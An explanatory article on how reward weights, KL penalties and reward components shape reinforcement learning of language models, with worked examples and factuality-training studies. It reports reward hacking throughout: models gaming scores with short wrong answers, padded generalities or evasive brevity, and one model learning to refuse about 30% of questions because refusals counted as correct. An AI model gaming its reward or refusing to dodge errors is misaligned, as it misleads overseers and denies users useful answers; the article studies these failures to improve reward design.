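# Reward weights in reinforcement learning: balancing accuracy, speed and safety

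## How a weighted reward shapes a model

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reinforcement learning late in development, after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing.

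People usually want a model's answers to be correct, fast and harmless. Developers therefore often score each quality separately, multiply each score by a reward weight that expresses its importance, and add up the results. Changing the weights can make the trained model more accurate but slower, or more cautious but less helpful. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shapes the behaviour that training produces. The signals it listed for ChatGPT were whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and liked by users.

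### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has assigned, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers.

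During training, the policy receives a prompt and writes several different answers, called rollouts. A scoring procedure gives each rollout a reward. The training program then calculates each rollout's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than expected, and adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The process then repeats with another prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this with older uses of reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole on a cart. There the program receives a reward at every moment, while a chatbot usually receives a single reward for the complete answer.

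Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, calculates the expected reward, or baseline, from the rollouts themselves. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all rollouts for the same prompt.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to the same question. Answer A is 600 tokens long, and a grader gives it 0.9 out of 1 for accuracy. Answer B is 100 tokens long and gets 0.7. The developer also wants quick replies. Since every token takes time to generate, the developer scores speed as 1 minus the token count divided by 1,000, which gives A 0.4 and B 0.9. Which answer training should reinforce depends on how the developer weights accuracy and speed.

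### Where the scores come from

Each separate score is a reward component. Some simple components come from checkers, which are programs that compare a mathematical result with the known solution, run code against tests, or confirm that an answer has the required format. Counting tokens is even simpler. In one experiment in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a length penalty began at 8,000 tokens and grew steadily until 16,000 tokens, beyond which the reward was zero.

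No program of this kind can check helpfulness. For such qualities developers train a reward model, a second AI model that scores outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the two scores into the chance that a person prefers the first answer:

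exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Training then adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When one answer scores one point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead asked people to mark the errors in an answer, and trained one reward model for each type of error. A component of the reward can also come from users, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users in this way.

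A single training run often combines several kinds of reward. For reasoning tasks and tasks in which the model uses software tools, the DeepSeek team combined a rule-based reward for the right outcome with a length penalty and a reward for sticking to one language. For general questions, it used a reward model that scored each answer against criteria specific to the prompt.

These scores are on largely unrelated scales. A checker may return only 0 or 1, while token counts run into the thousands. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no natural zero because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every answer's score does not change the predicted preferences. The reward's designer has to put the components on comparable scales before adding them, and the choice of scaling already affects the balance.

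### The weighted sum and its exchange rate

The total reward, or weighted sum, is

R = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2 + ... + wn × rn

where r1 to rn are the reward components and w1 to wn their reward weights. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as common practice to keep the weights fixed for the whole of training.

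With weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for speed, answer A earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 and answer B, the short one, earns 0.80. Subtracting the average of 0.725 gives advantages of −0.075 for A and +0.075 for B, so training makes B more likely. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for speed, A earns 0.80 and B earns 0.74. The advantages become +0.03 for A and −0.03 for B, so training now makes A more likely, even though the answers and their component scores are the same.

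The two totals are equal at an accuracy weight of about 0.71, and the preference changes at that point. A scores 0.2 higher on accuracy and 0.5 lower on speed, so it has the higher total only if the accuracy weight is more than 2.5 times the speed weight. Weights of 0.71 and 0.29 are in that ratio, up to rounding.

This makes the ratio an exchange rate between qualities. At equal weights, one extra percentage point of accuracy offsets 10 extra tokens. At 0.8 and 0.2, it offsets 40. Answer A uses 500 extra tokens to gain 20 points of accuracy, or 25 tokens per point, so the trade lowers the reward at equal weights and raises it at 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is often easier to judge in these natural units, because a developer with no opinion on whether 0.8 is a good weight may still have a firm view on how long a user would wait for a somewhat more reliable answer.

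The exchange rate depends on the units of the scores as much as on the weights. If the developer had divided the token count by 2,000 instead of 1,000, the speed gap between A and B would shrink from 0.5 to 0.25, and the preference would switch at an accuracy weight of 0.56, even though the developer's priorities had not changed. Some training methods also rescale rewards automatically, which can shift the balance again.

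Only differences in reward between rollouts affect training. If A and B are both harmless and both score 1.0 on a safety component, that component adds the same amount to each total, whatever its weight. Its effective weight, meaning its actual influence on training, is therefore zero for this prompt. Rafailov and colleagues give the general rule that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ by the same amount for every answer to a given prompt.

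### The KL penalty and the overall size of the weights

The totals determine which answer gains probability, but not how far the policy moves. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if training maximised only the reward, the ideal policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. With answers A and B, any accuracy weight above 0.71 would then produce a model that always gives answer A, so 0.72 would have the same effect as 0.99. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

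The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has drifted from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Training then maximises the average reward minus beta times this divergence, where beta sets the strength of the charge. The best policy under this rule has an exact form, which Korbak and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues and others all use:

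new probability = starting probability × exp(R / beta) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer's new probability is its starting probability, scaled up or down according to its reward.

Suppose that the starting model gives A and B equal chances, that no other answer is possible, and that beta is 0.1. At equal weights the multipliers are exp(6.5), about 665, for A and exp(8.0), about 2,981, for B. A's share is 665 out of 3,646, or 18%. At 0.8 and 0.2 the multipliers are exp(8.0) and exp(7.4), and A's share is 65%. The switch has become a dial:

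| Accuracy weight | Speed weight | Reward of A | Reward of B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 18% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 31% |
| 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 79% |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 88% |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the best policy still gives the worse-scoring answer about a third of the time, because giving A more often would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always gave A would earn a reward of 0.80 but incur a penalty of 0.069, for a net of 0.731. One that stayed at half and half would incur no penalty and earn 0.770. The best policy gives A 65% of the time, with an average reward of 0.779 and a penalty of 0.004, for a net of 0.774.

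*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) gives the same solution for a weighted sum of rewards, where each component contributes its own multiplier. In the example, accuracy at weight 0.8 favours A by a factor of exp(1.6), about 5, and speed at weight 0.2 favours B by a factor of exp(1.0), about 2.7. Dividing the first factor by the second gives A odds of 1.8 to 1, which is the same as the 65% probability.

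Because R and beta appear in the formula only as R divided by beta, multiplying every weight by a constant has the same effect as dividing beta by that constant. Weights of 1.6 and 0.4 with a beta of 0.1 give A a share of 77%, and so do weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with a beta of 0.05. Liu and colleagues imitated different values of this multiplier on a chat model, Zephyr-7b, and asked it how to make a fake credit card. At a multiplier of 0, which is the model before preference training, it gave instructions. At 1 it strongly advised against it, and at 10 it still refused, but its sentences were becoming incoherent.

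A developer can accidentally weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Raising the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 2 and leaving the speed weight at 0.5 produces the same four-to-one ratio as 0.8 and 0.2, but A's share rises to 82% instead of 65% because the weights now add up to 2.5 instead of 1. To change only the ratio, the developer has to keep the total fixed.

The starting model matters as much as the reward. If it gives answer A a probability of 10% instead of 50%, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 raise A's probability to only 17%. Putting all the weight on accuracy raises it to only 45%, so no pair of positive weights that sums to one can make A the more likely answer at a beta of 0.1. The developer would have to lower beta or scale up both weights.

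In practice beta is usually small. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to keep such training stable, treats values up to 0.1 as standard and 1.0 as a stress test. At 1.0, changing from equal weights to 0.8 and 0.2 would raise A's share only from 46% to just over 51%. Lambert writes that most systems trained on human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026, but the DeepSeek team found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent work that drops the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. It also cites growing evidence that models trained on checkable answers lose variety. They succeed more often on a single attempt, but given many attempts they sometimes solve fewer problems than the model they started from. Without a penalty, the formula no longer applies, and the effect of changing the weights depends heavily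 on the length of the training run.

### Trade-off curves

Neither A nor B beats the other on both scores. A third answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and a speed of 0.8 would score lower than B on both, so no positive weights could make it the winner. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of results where no quality can improve without another getting worse. Changing the weights moves a model along this curve but does not make it better at everything. On some curves, no weighted sum can reach every point.

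DeepSeek's two versions of its V3.2 model give a rough picture of such a curve. The company trained the standard version under stricter limits on length, to save cost and time, and an experimental version called Speciale with a reduced length penalty. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the standard version scored 93.1% with about 16,000 tokens per answer, and Speciale scored 96.0% with about 23,000. On another competition, HMMT of February 2025, the standard version scored 92.5% with 19,000 tokens and Speciale 99.2% with 27,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale on reasoning data alone and added material on proofs. Still, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with 7,000 extra tokens on AIME and by 6.7 points with 8,000 on HMMT, which suggests that the same pair of weights can sacrifice more accuracy for brevity on some kinds of problem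 than on others.

*Learning to Learn from Context* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Adding the length penalty to an otherwise similar reward greatly shortened the model's reasoning, to a median of about 4,000 tokens. It also cut accuracy on the CL-bench benchmark from 24.6% to 20.9%, probably because some tasks needed the longer reasoning.

### What a weight cannot repair

All of this assumes that each component measures the quality it is named after. Suppose the accuracy score is really the share of sentences without an error. Answer C is one safe, empty sentence of 20 tokens. It scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.98 for speed, so it beats A and B at every setting of the weights. Putting more weight on accuracy doesn't help, because the accuracy score is itself flawed.

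In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which rewarded factual support alone, one model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, since the surest way to avoid an unsupported sentence is to write fewer sentences. The researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained a small summarising model on a reward for length. As they weakened the KL penalty, which amounts to giving length more weight, the length reward rose and the summaries got worse compared with the starting model's.

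Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the reward in a way its designers did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a reward as open to hacking if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the reward but the second better serves the designer's true goal.

Wrong weights alone can cause reward hacking, even when every component is sound. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that earns one point for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, the equal weights do no harm, because they never reverse the true order of two cleaning plans. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than by cleaning the kitchen alone. Weights can therefore be somewhat wrong without harm, at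 least for a robot with a short list of possible plans. The condition is much stricter for policies that choose actions by chance, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the full range of such policies, a reward is safe from hacking only if it ranks them exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two rates them all equally. They call their definition conservative because it counts a reward as hackable if any change of policy would raise the reward while serving the true goal less well, even though training may never find that change.

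Yuan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a reward that gave equal weight to three reasonable goals: a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the model shifted to short, well-formatted but wrong answers, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while the accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

A correct answer in the right format would have received a higher reward than these short wrong ones, so the formula for the best policy does not predict the failure. The failure arose during training. Format and length were easy to learn, and once short wrong answers filled the rollouts, few correct ones remained to reinforce. When every rollout in a group is wrong, all have the same accuracy, so the effective weight of accuracy is zero, whatever its assigned weight. By the end of training, the average accuracy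 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct over three mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 55.9% to 37.5%. The same equal weights raised the average accuracy of a weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

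## Factual accuracy, relevance and detail in long answers

A program can't check an explanation of a disease or a biography against a known solution, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. A good reply may contain 40 claims, some true, some false and some irrelevant. A reward for accuracy alone can make answers shorter, so developers who train models to be accurate in long answers tend to add rewards for relevance and detail, which they then have to weigh against accuracy.

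### An early experiment with three reward models

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error that people had marked. They called this method Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their policy was T5-large, a language model that is small by today's standards. It received a question and several passages containing relevant facts, and wrote an answer of a few sentences.

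The relevance model scored each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, as +1 if it detected nothing irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and −1 if it did. The factuality model compared each whole sentence with the passages and scored it +1 or −1 for factual accuracy. The completeness model gave the entire answer a single score. The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

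The researchers then varied the relevance weight and left the other two alone:

| Relevance weight | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 132 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 146 |

Lowering the relevance model's weight raised factuality by 10 percentage points, although the weight on factuality did not change. The language model could fill an answer by addressing the question directly or by copying background from the passages. Copied sentences usually passed the factuality check, because the check used the same passages. Direct answers were riskier, and contained more than 80% of the factual errors that people marked. The relevance model tended to penalise background, so lowering its weight reduced the penalty for copying. Answers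 grew longer, and a larger share of their sentences passed the factuality check.

A small change in the relevance weight can determine whether a copied sentence raises or lowers the reward. Suppose the model adds one such sentence, and the factuality model accepts it but the relevance model rejects both halves. The sentence adds 0.5 to the reward for factuality and subtracts twice the relevance weight. Not counting any gain in completeness, the net effect is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2.

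One test question was when the French joined the American Revolution. The model trained at 0.4 copied three sentences about French aid. The model trained at 0.3 added a fourth, on Britain's declaration of war in March 1778, and the one trained at 0.2 also named two treaties in that sentence. The researchers read 30 random examples and found the expected pattern in 24.

They also removed one component at a time, and measured the results on a separate set of questions:

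| Components in the reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 100 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 176 |
| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 77 |
| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 92 |

Without the relevance component, the model copied long stretches of the passages and repeated itself. Its factuality fell, although cutting the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 had raised factuality, so extrapolating from the first table would have predicted the opposite result. Without the factuality component, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Its factuality score ended below the 73.5% it had before reinforcement learning.

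The relevance model was right only about 70% of the time. The researchers examined 20 of its errors, and in all of them it had either rejected useful background information or accepted irrelevant background information. The weight they had varied therefore acted mainly on the kind of text that the relevance model classified least accurately.

### The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*

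*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study first released in August 2025, trained a model to answer from memory, whereas T5-large was given the facts. The researchers were concerned about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In long answers, the share of supported claims was 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points lower for QwQ-32B than for comparable models without such reasoning. The researchers suspected that training which mostly rewards mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy.

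Their reward has three components:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a checker finds supported. The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second term rewards detail, using a logarithm so that each further supported claim adds less than the one before. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 if not. Lambda (λ) and mu (μ) are the reward weights for detail and relevance, while accuracy has a fixed weight of 1. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

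The checker, VeriScore, uses a language model to split the answer into separate claims, runs a Google search for each one, and uses a language model to decide whether the results support it. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so the researchers ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. The judge in the third component was the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote its own answer and then compared it with the one being judged.

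The researchers added the detail component because precision alone favours short answers, and the relevance component because counting supported claims is also easy to exploit. In an early run, the model answered the prompt "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then filled the answer with correct facts about immigration law.

### Three answers scored by hand

In an invented example, a judge compares each of three answers to the same question with a reference answer. The short answer makes 5 claims, all supported. The focused answer makes 25 claims, of which 20 are supported. The padded answer makes 50 claims, of which 43 are supported because many are safe generalities. The judge prefers the focused answer to the reference, but prefers the reference to the other two.

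With λ at 0.01, μ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

- Short: 5/6 + 0.01 × 1.79 + 0 = 0.851
- Focused: 20/26 + 0.01 × 3.04 + 0.1 = 0.900
- Padded: 43/51 + 0.01 × 3.78 + 0 = 0.881

The winner changes with the weights:

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Short | Focused | Padded | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.843 | Padded |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.851 | 0.800 | 0.881 | Padded |
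| 0 | 0.1 | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.843 | Focused |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.851 | 0.900 | 0.881 | Focused |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.013 | 1.174 | 1.222 | Padded |

With μ at 0.1, the padded answer overtakes the focused one once λ passes about 0.035.

The researchers added the "+1" in the first term to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises short answers. An answer with one claim can score at most 0.5, and one with five claims at most 0.83. Without the "+1", the short answer would score a perfect 1.0 and beat both of the others on accuracy alone.

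At μ = 0.1, beating the reference adds as much reward as a 10-percentage-point increase in precision. Doubling the number of supported claims adds as much as an increase of about 0.7 points at λ = 0.01 and about 7 points at λ = 0.1.

### What the weights did in training

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers to about 3,000 prompts, and then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 more, sampling four rollouts for each. They tested it on six sets of questions:

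- LongFact: 250 questions about particular objects or concepts, each needing several paragraphs
- FAVA: 141 requests for information that call for several sources
- AlpacaFact: 241 fact-seeking instructions from real users
- Biography: 183 requests for the life of a person with a Wikipedia page
- FactBench-Hard: 532 difficult prompts taken from chat logs
- Factory-Hard: difficult prompts that people had verified, from a collection on which leading models reached only about 40% precision

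For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the starting model, so 50% means no change in overall quality. The figures below are averages over the six sets.

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
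| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the starting model's answers. The reward, F / (T + 1), depends only on the number of supported claims (F) and total claims (T), not on whether the claims are relevant to the question. It also favours general statements, which are less likely to be wrong than names or dates, even where the user wanted the name. Training for precision often leaves answers with less detail, but here the number of supported claims per answer rose even as the total fell from about 46 to 40. The "+1" may be part of the reason, since it lowers the reward most for answers with few claims.

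Adding a small weight on detail then made relevance worse but raised precision. A safe fact about a neighbouring subject increases both terms of the reward. It adds one to F, and it raises the ratio because it is more likely to be correct than the average claim in the answer. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined the answers, they found more general statements, which were correct but less pertinent. The accuracy and detail terms both favoured such statements, and the reward gave no weight to relevance.

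Giving relevance a weight of 0.1 brought the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding accuracy alone. Adding a detail weight of 0.01 produced 13% more supported claims but lowered precision by 1 point and slightly reduced the win rate. With a detail weight of 0.1, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but its answers were padded again and the win rate fell to 45.7%.

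With μ at 0.1, the researchers consider a λ of 0 reasonable for users who want accurate and directly relevant answers, and a λ of 0.01 reasonable for those who want more detail and don't mind some related material. Both settings keep the win rate above 50%, and the researchers chose a λ of 0 for their main model. The choice is a judgement about what users want, and gaps of one or two points between single training runs are too small to settle it.

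The weights did not predict the size of the effects well. With λ at 0.01, adding the relevance component raised the win rate by 14.9 points and lowered precision by 7.4. At the training weights, that gain in win rate is worth only 1.5 points of precision, so on these test results the model trained without the relevance component would have earned more even under the reward that included it. Training and testing used different judges, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that W jumps by 0.1 from one rollout to the next, while precision may differ little between answers to the same prompt, so the effective weight of relevance could be well above its assigned weight.

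The averages also combine very different results across benchmarks. On Biography, the main model's precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of its claims about people's lives were still unsupported. Its win rate ranged from 47.1% on Factory-Hard to 65.2% on LongFact.

In one example, when asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the starting model invented a riot in 1839 and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left these out and gave the hospital's street address and its founding as an almshouse in 1736. It also included statements that a fact-checker will mark as supported but few readers will learn anything from, such as that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties and, like many others, played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic.

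For comparison, the researchers tried direct preference optimization, which trains on a fixed set of paired better and worse answers instead of sampling new ones. They picked the better answer in each pair by precision alone. The resulting model's precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

### Evasive brevity and all-or-nothing rewards

A stricter approach gives no credit for a partly correct answer. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 for containing little information and another 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

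Under this rule, each added claim raises the risk that the answer fails. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a short answer with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and scores 0.57 on average after the full 0.2 penalty for thin content. A detailed answer with 20 claims passes only 36% of the time and scores 0.36 on average. The penalty would need a weight of more than 0.4 for the detailed answer to score higher. If each claim is 99% reliable, the detailed answer averages 0.82 and the short one 0.75, so the original weight of 0.2 is enough. The right weight therefore depends on how reliable the model's claims are, which differs between subjects and changes during training.

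The results fit this arithmetic. When MiMo-7B answered questions about a supplied document, the share of its answers in which every claim was supported rose from 35% before training to 79% after, while the average number of claims fell from 14.2 to 5.4. Multiplying the number of claims by the share of claims that were supported gives about 12 supported claims per answer before training and 5 after. On a biography test, Qwen3-4B's share of fully correct answers rose from 5% to 44%. However, it had also learned to refuse about 30% of the questions, and the scoring counted refusals as correct, so they probably make up most of that 44%.

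Wang and colleagues call the brief, uninformative answers an evasive strategy and tried two other remedies. The first rewarded an answer when a judge found it more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers think the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the short ones. The second remedy rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer, but their accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared on all three long-answer tests. This ratio counted every claim, supported or not, whereas the detail term in the Meta study counts only supported claims.

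Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had more success with an all-or-nothing reward. A language model compares the whole answer with documents retrieved from the web and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. On biography questions, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all the dropped claims were wrong.

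They also trained the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, on a VeriScore reward. Averaged over two long-answer tests, the share of wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with VeriScore and to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward. The two trained models differed more in general quality. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to everyday instructions, the starting model scored 54.7, the VeriScore model 42.2 and the all-or-nothing model 53.9. The VeriScore model had learned to add correct but irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with broad, trivially true statements. The Meta researchers had seen the same decline until they gave relevance a weight in the reward.

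The KL penalty is probably one reason this model kept its correct claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with beta at 0.001 a model could exploit the all-or-nothing reward by giving very short answers, and that raising beta to 0.003 prevented this. The penalty indirectly rewards detail here because the starting model writes informative answers. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, but the two studies also used different training questions and rewards, so the comparison between them is only suggestive, though the beta experiment supports the same explanation.

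General quality still declined when the researchers converted VeriScore to a yes-or-no score with a pass mark of 0.5. It also declined when they had the same verifier rate answers from 0 to 10, because the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. They conclude that the reward works because it is binary and also judges the answer as a whole.

The two methods differed much less in a later comparison. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with each reward and scored them on a combination of precision and the number of supported claims, averaged over five tests. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with VeriScore and to 68.1 with the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen3-8B started at 65.6 and ended at 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. Methods that teach a model to decline when unsure did far worse, cutting Qwen3-8B's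 score to 30.2, because an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

### Rewards for coverage

The opposite mistake is to reward coverage without rewarding accuracy. Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of weighted points that a good answer should contain. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a reward equal to the weighted share of rubric points covered. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. In a comparison that did not use the rubrics, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's only 3.1% of the time.

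The rubrics already included some points about what to avoid, and an obvious fix was to give these more weight, but it barely helped. The answers stayed as long, precision fell to 24.2%, and the win rate was 8.5%. Rubrics of this kind mostly list things to include. In the collection that Ryu and colleagues used, only about 9% of the points describe something to leave out. Giving those points more weight cannot penalise a false or useless sentence that none of them mentions.

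A new component worked much better. A grader split each answer into sentences and judged whether each was factually correct and whether it contributed enough to the rubric, with less credit for sentences that repeated one another. Precision was the share that passed both tests. The researchers then combined precision P and coverage C in a formula that is not a weighted sum:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × C / (β² × P + C)

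Values of β above 1 favour coverage, and values below 1 favour precision. This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. At β = 1, an answer with a precision of 0.9 and coverage of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. A plain average would give both answers 0.5. The formula therefore makes it hard for a model to make up for low coverage with high precision, or the reverse.

| How the reward combined the two | Coverage | Precision |
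|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| Formula with β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| Formula with β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Formula with β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |

With the plain average, high precision made up for low coverage during training. With β at 1, the win rate against the starting model was 68.0%. Raising β from 1 to 1.25 increased coverage by 3.3 points but reduced precision by 4.2. Raising it further to 2 reduced precision by another 5.4 points without increasing coverage, even though the formula now favoured coverage more strongly.

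Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the Chinese company Baidu, varied the balance over a wider range. They asked the starting model each question eight times, checked the resulting claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist. The reward combined recall (covering the checklist), precision (not contradicting it) and truthfulness (scored by a small model trained to recognise reliable claims), with weights that added up to 1. The table shows four of the settings for Qwen2.5-14B, with recall and precision from the LongWiki test and the win rate from LongFact.

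| Recall weight | Precision weight | Truthfulness weight | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 67.9% | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Raising the truthfulness weight from zero to one half increased precision by almost 13 points without lowering recall. Recall fell when its own weight went from a quarter to zero. A developer who tried only the first and last settings would see a steep trade-off between accuracy and coverage and might miss the second setting, which is a much better compromise. Li and colleagues chose that setting.

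The researchers also tested the simpler idea of rewarding the number of claims. A reasoning model of the same size, trained with FActScore, an older checker similar to VeriScore, won only 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact. Adding a term for the number of claims raised that to 70.3%, but lowered precision by 2.3 points on LongFact and 7.9 on LongWiki. Rewarding claim counts can therefore work, but the same weight reduced precision more than three times as much on LongWiki as on LongFact.

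### Truth, or agreement with a checker

All these scores depend on what a checker accepts. VeriScore counts a claim as a failure if the search results do not support it, so a true but obscure fact lowers the reward. The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues fails an answer only if a document contradicts it, so a false but obscure claim can pass. Both rules are defensible, but they train a model to behave differently on poorly documented subjects.

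The checkers also make mistakes. Ryu and colleagues compared possible graders with the majority view of three leading models on 40 answers. For factual correctness, the grader they chose had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the weakest candidate had 0.35. For whether a sentence was necessary, the chosen grader's correlation was only 0.53. When Wang and colleagues tried a different judge during training, the results got worse. They preferred the stricter judge, although it too sometimes makes things up.

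General-purpose judges are even weaker at assessing facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in an answer, the judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. Training on that judge's scores alone increased the share of wrong claims from 61.9% to 65.4%. Such a judge can serve as the relevance component, as in the Meta study, but it cannot replace the accuracy component.

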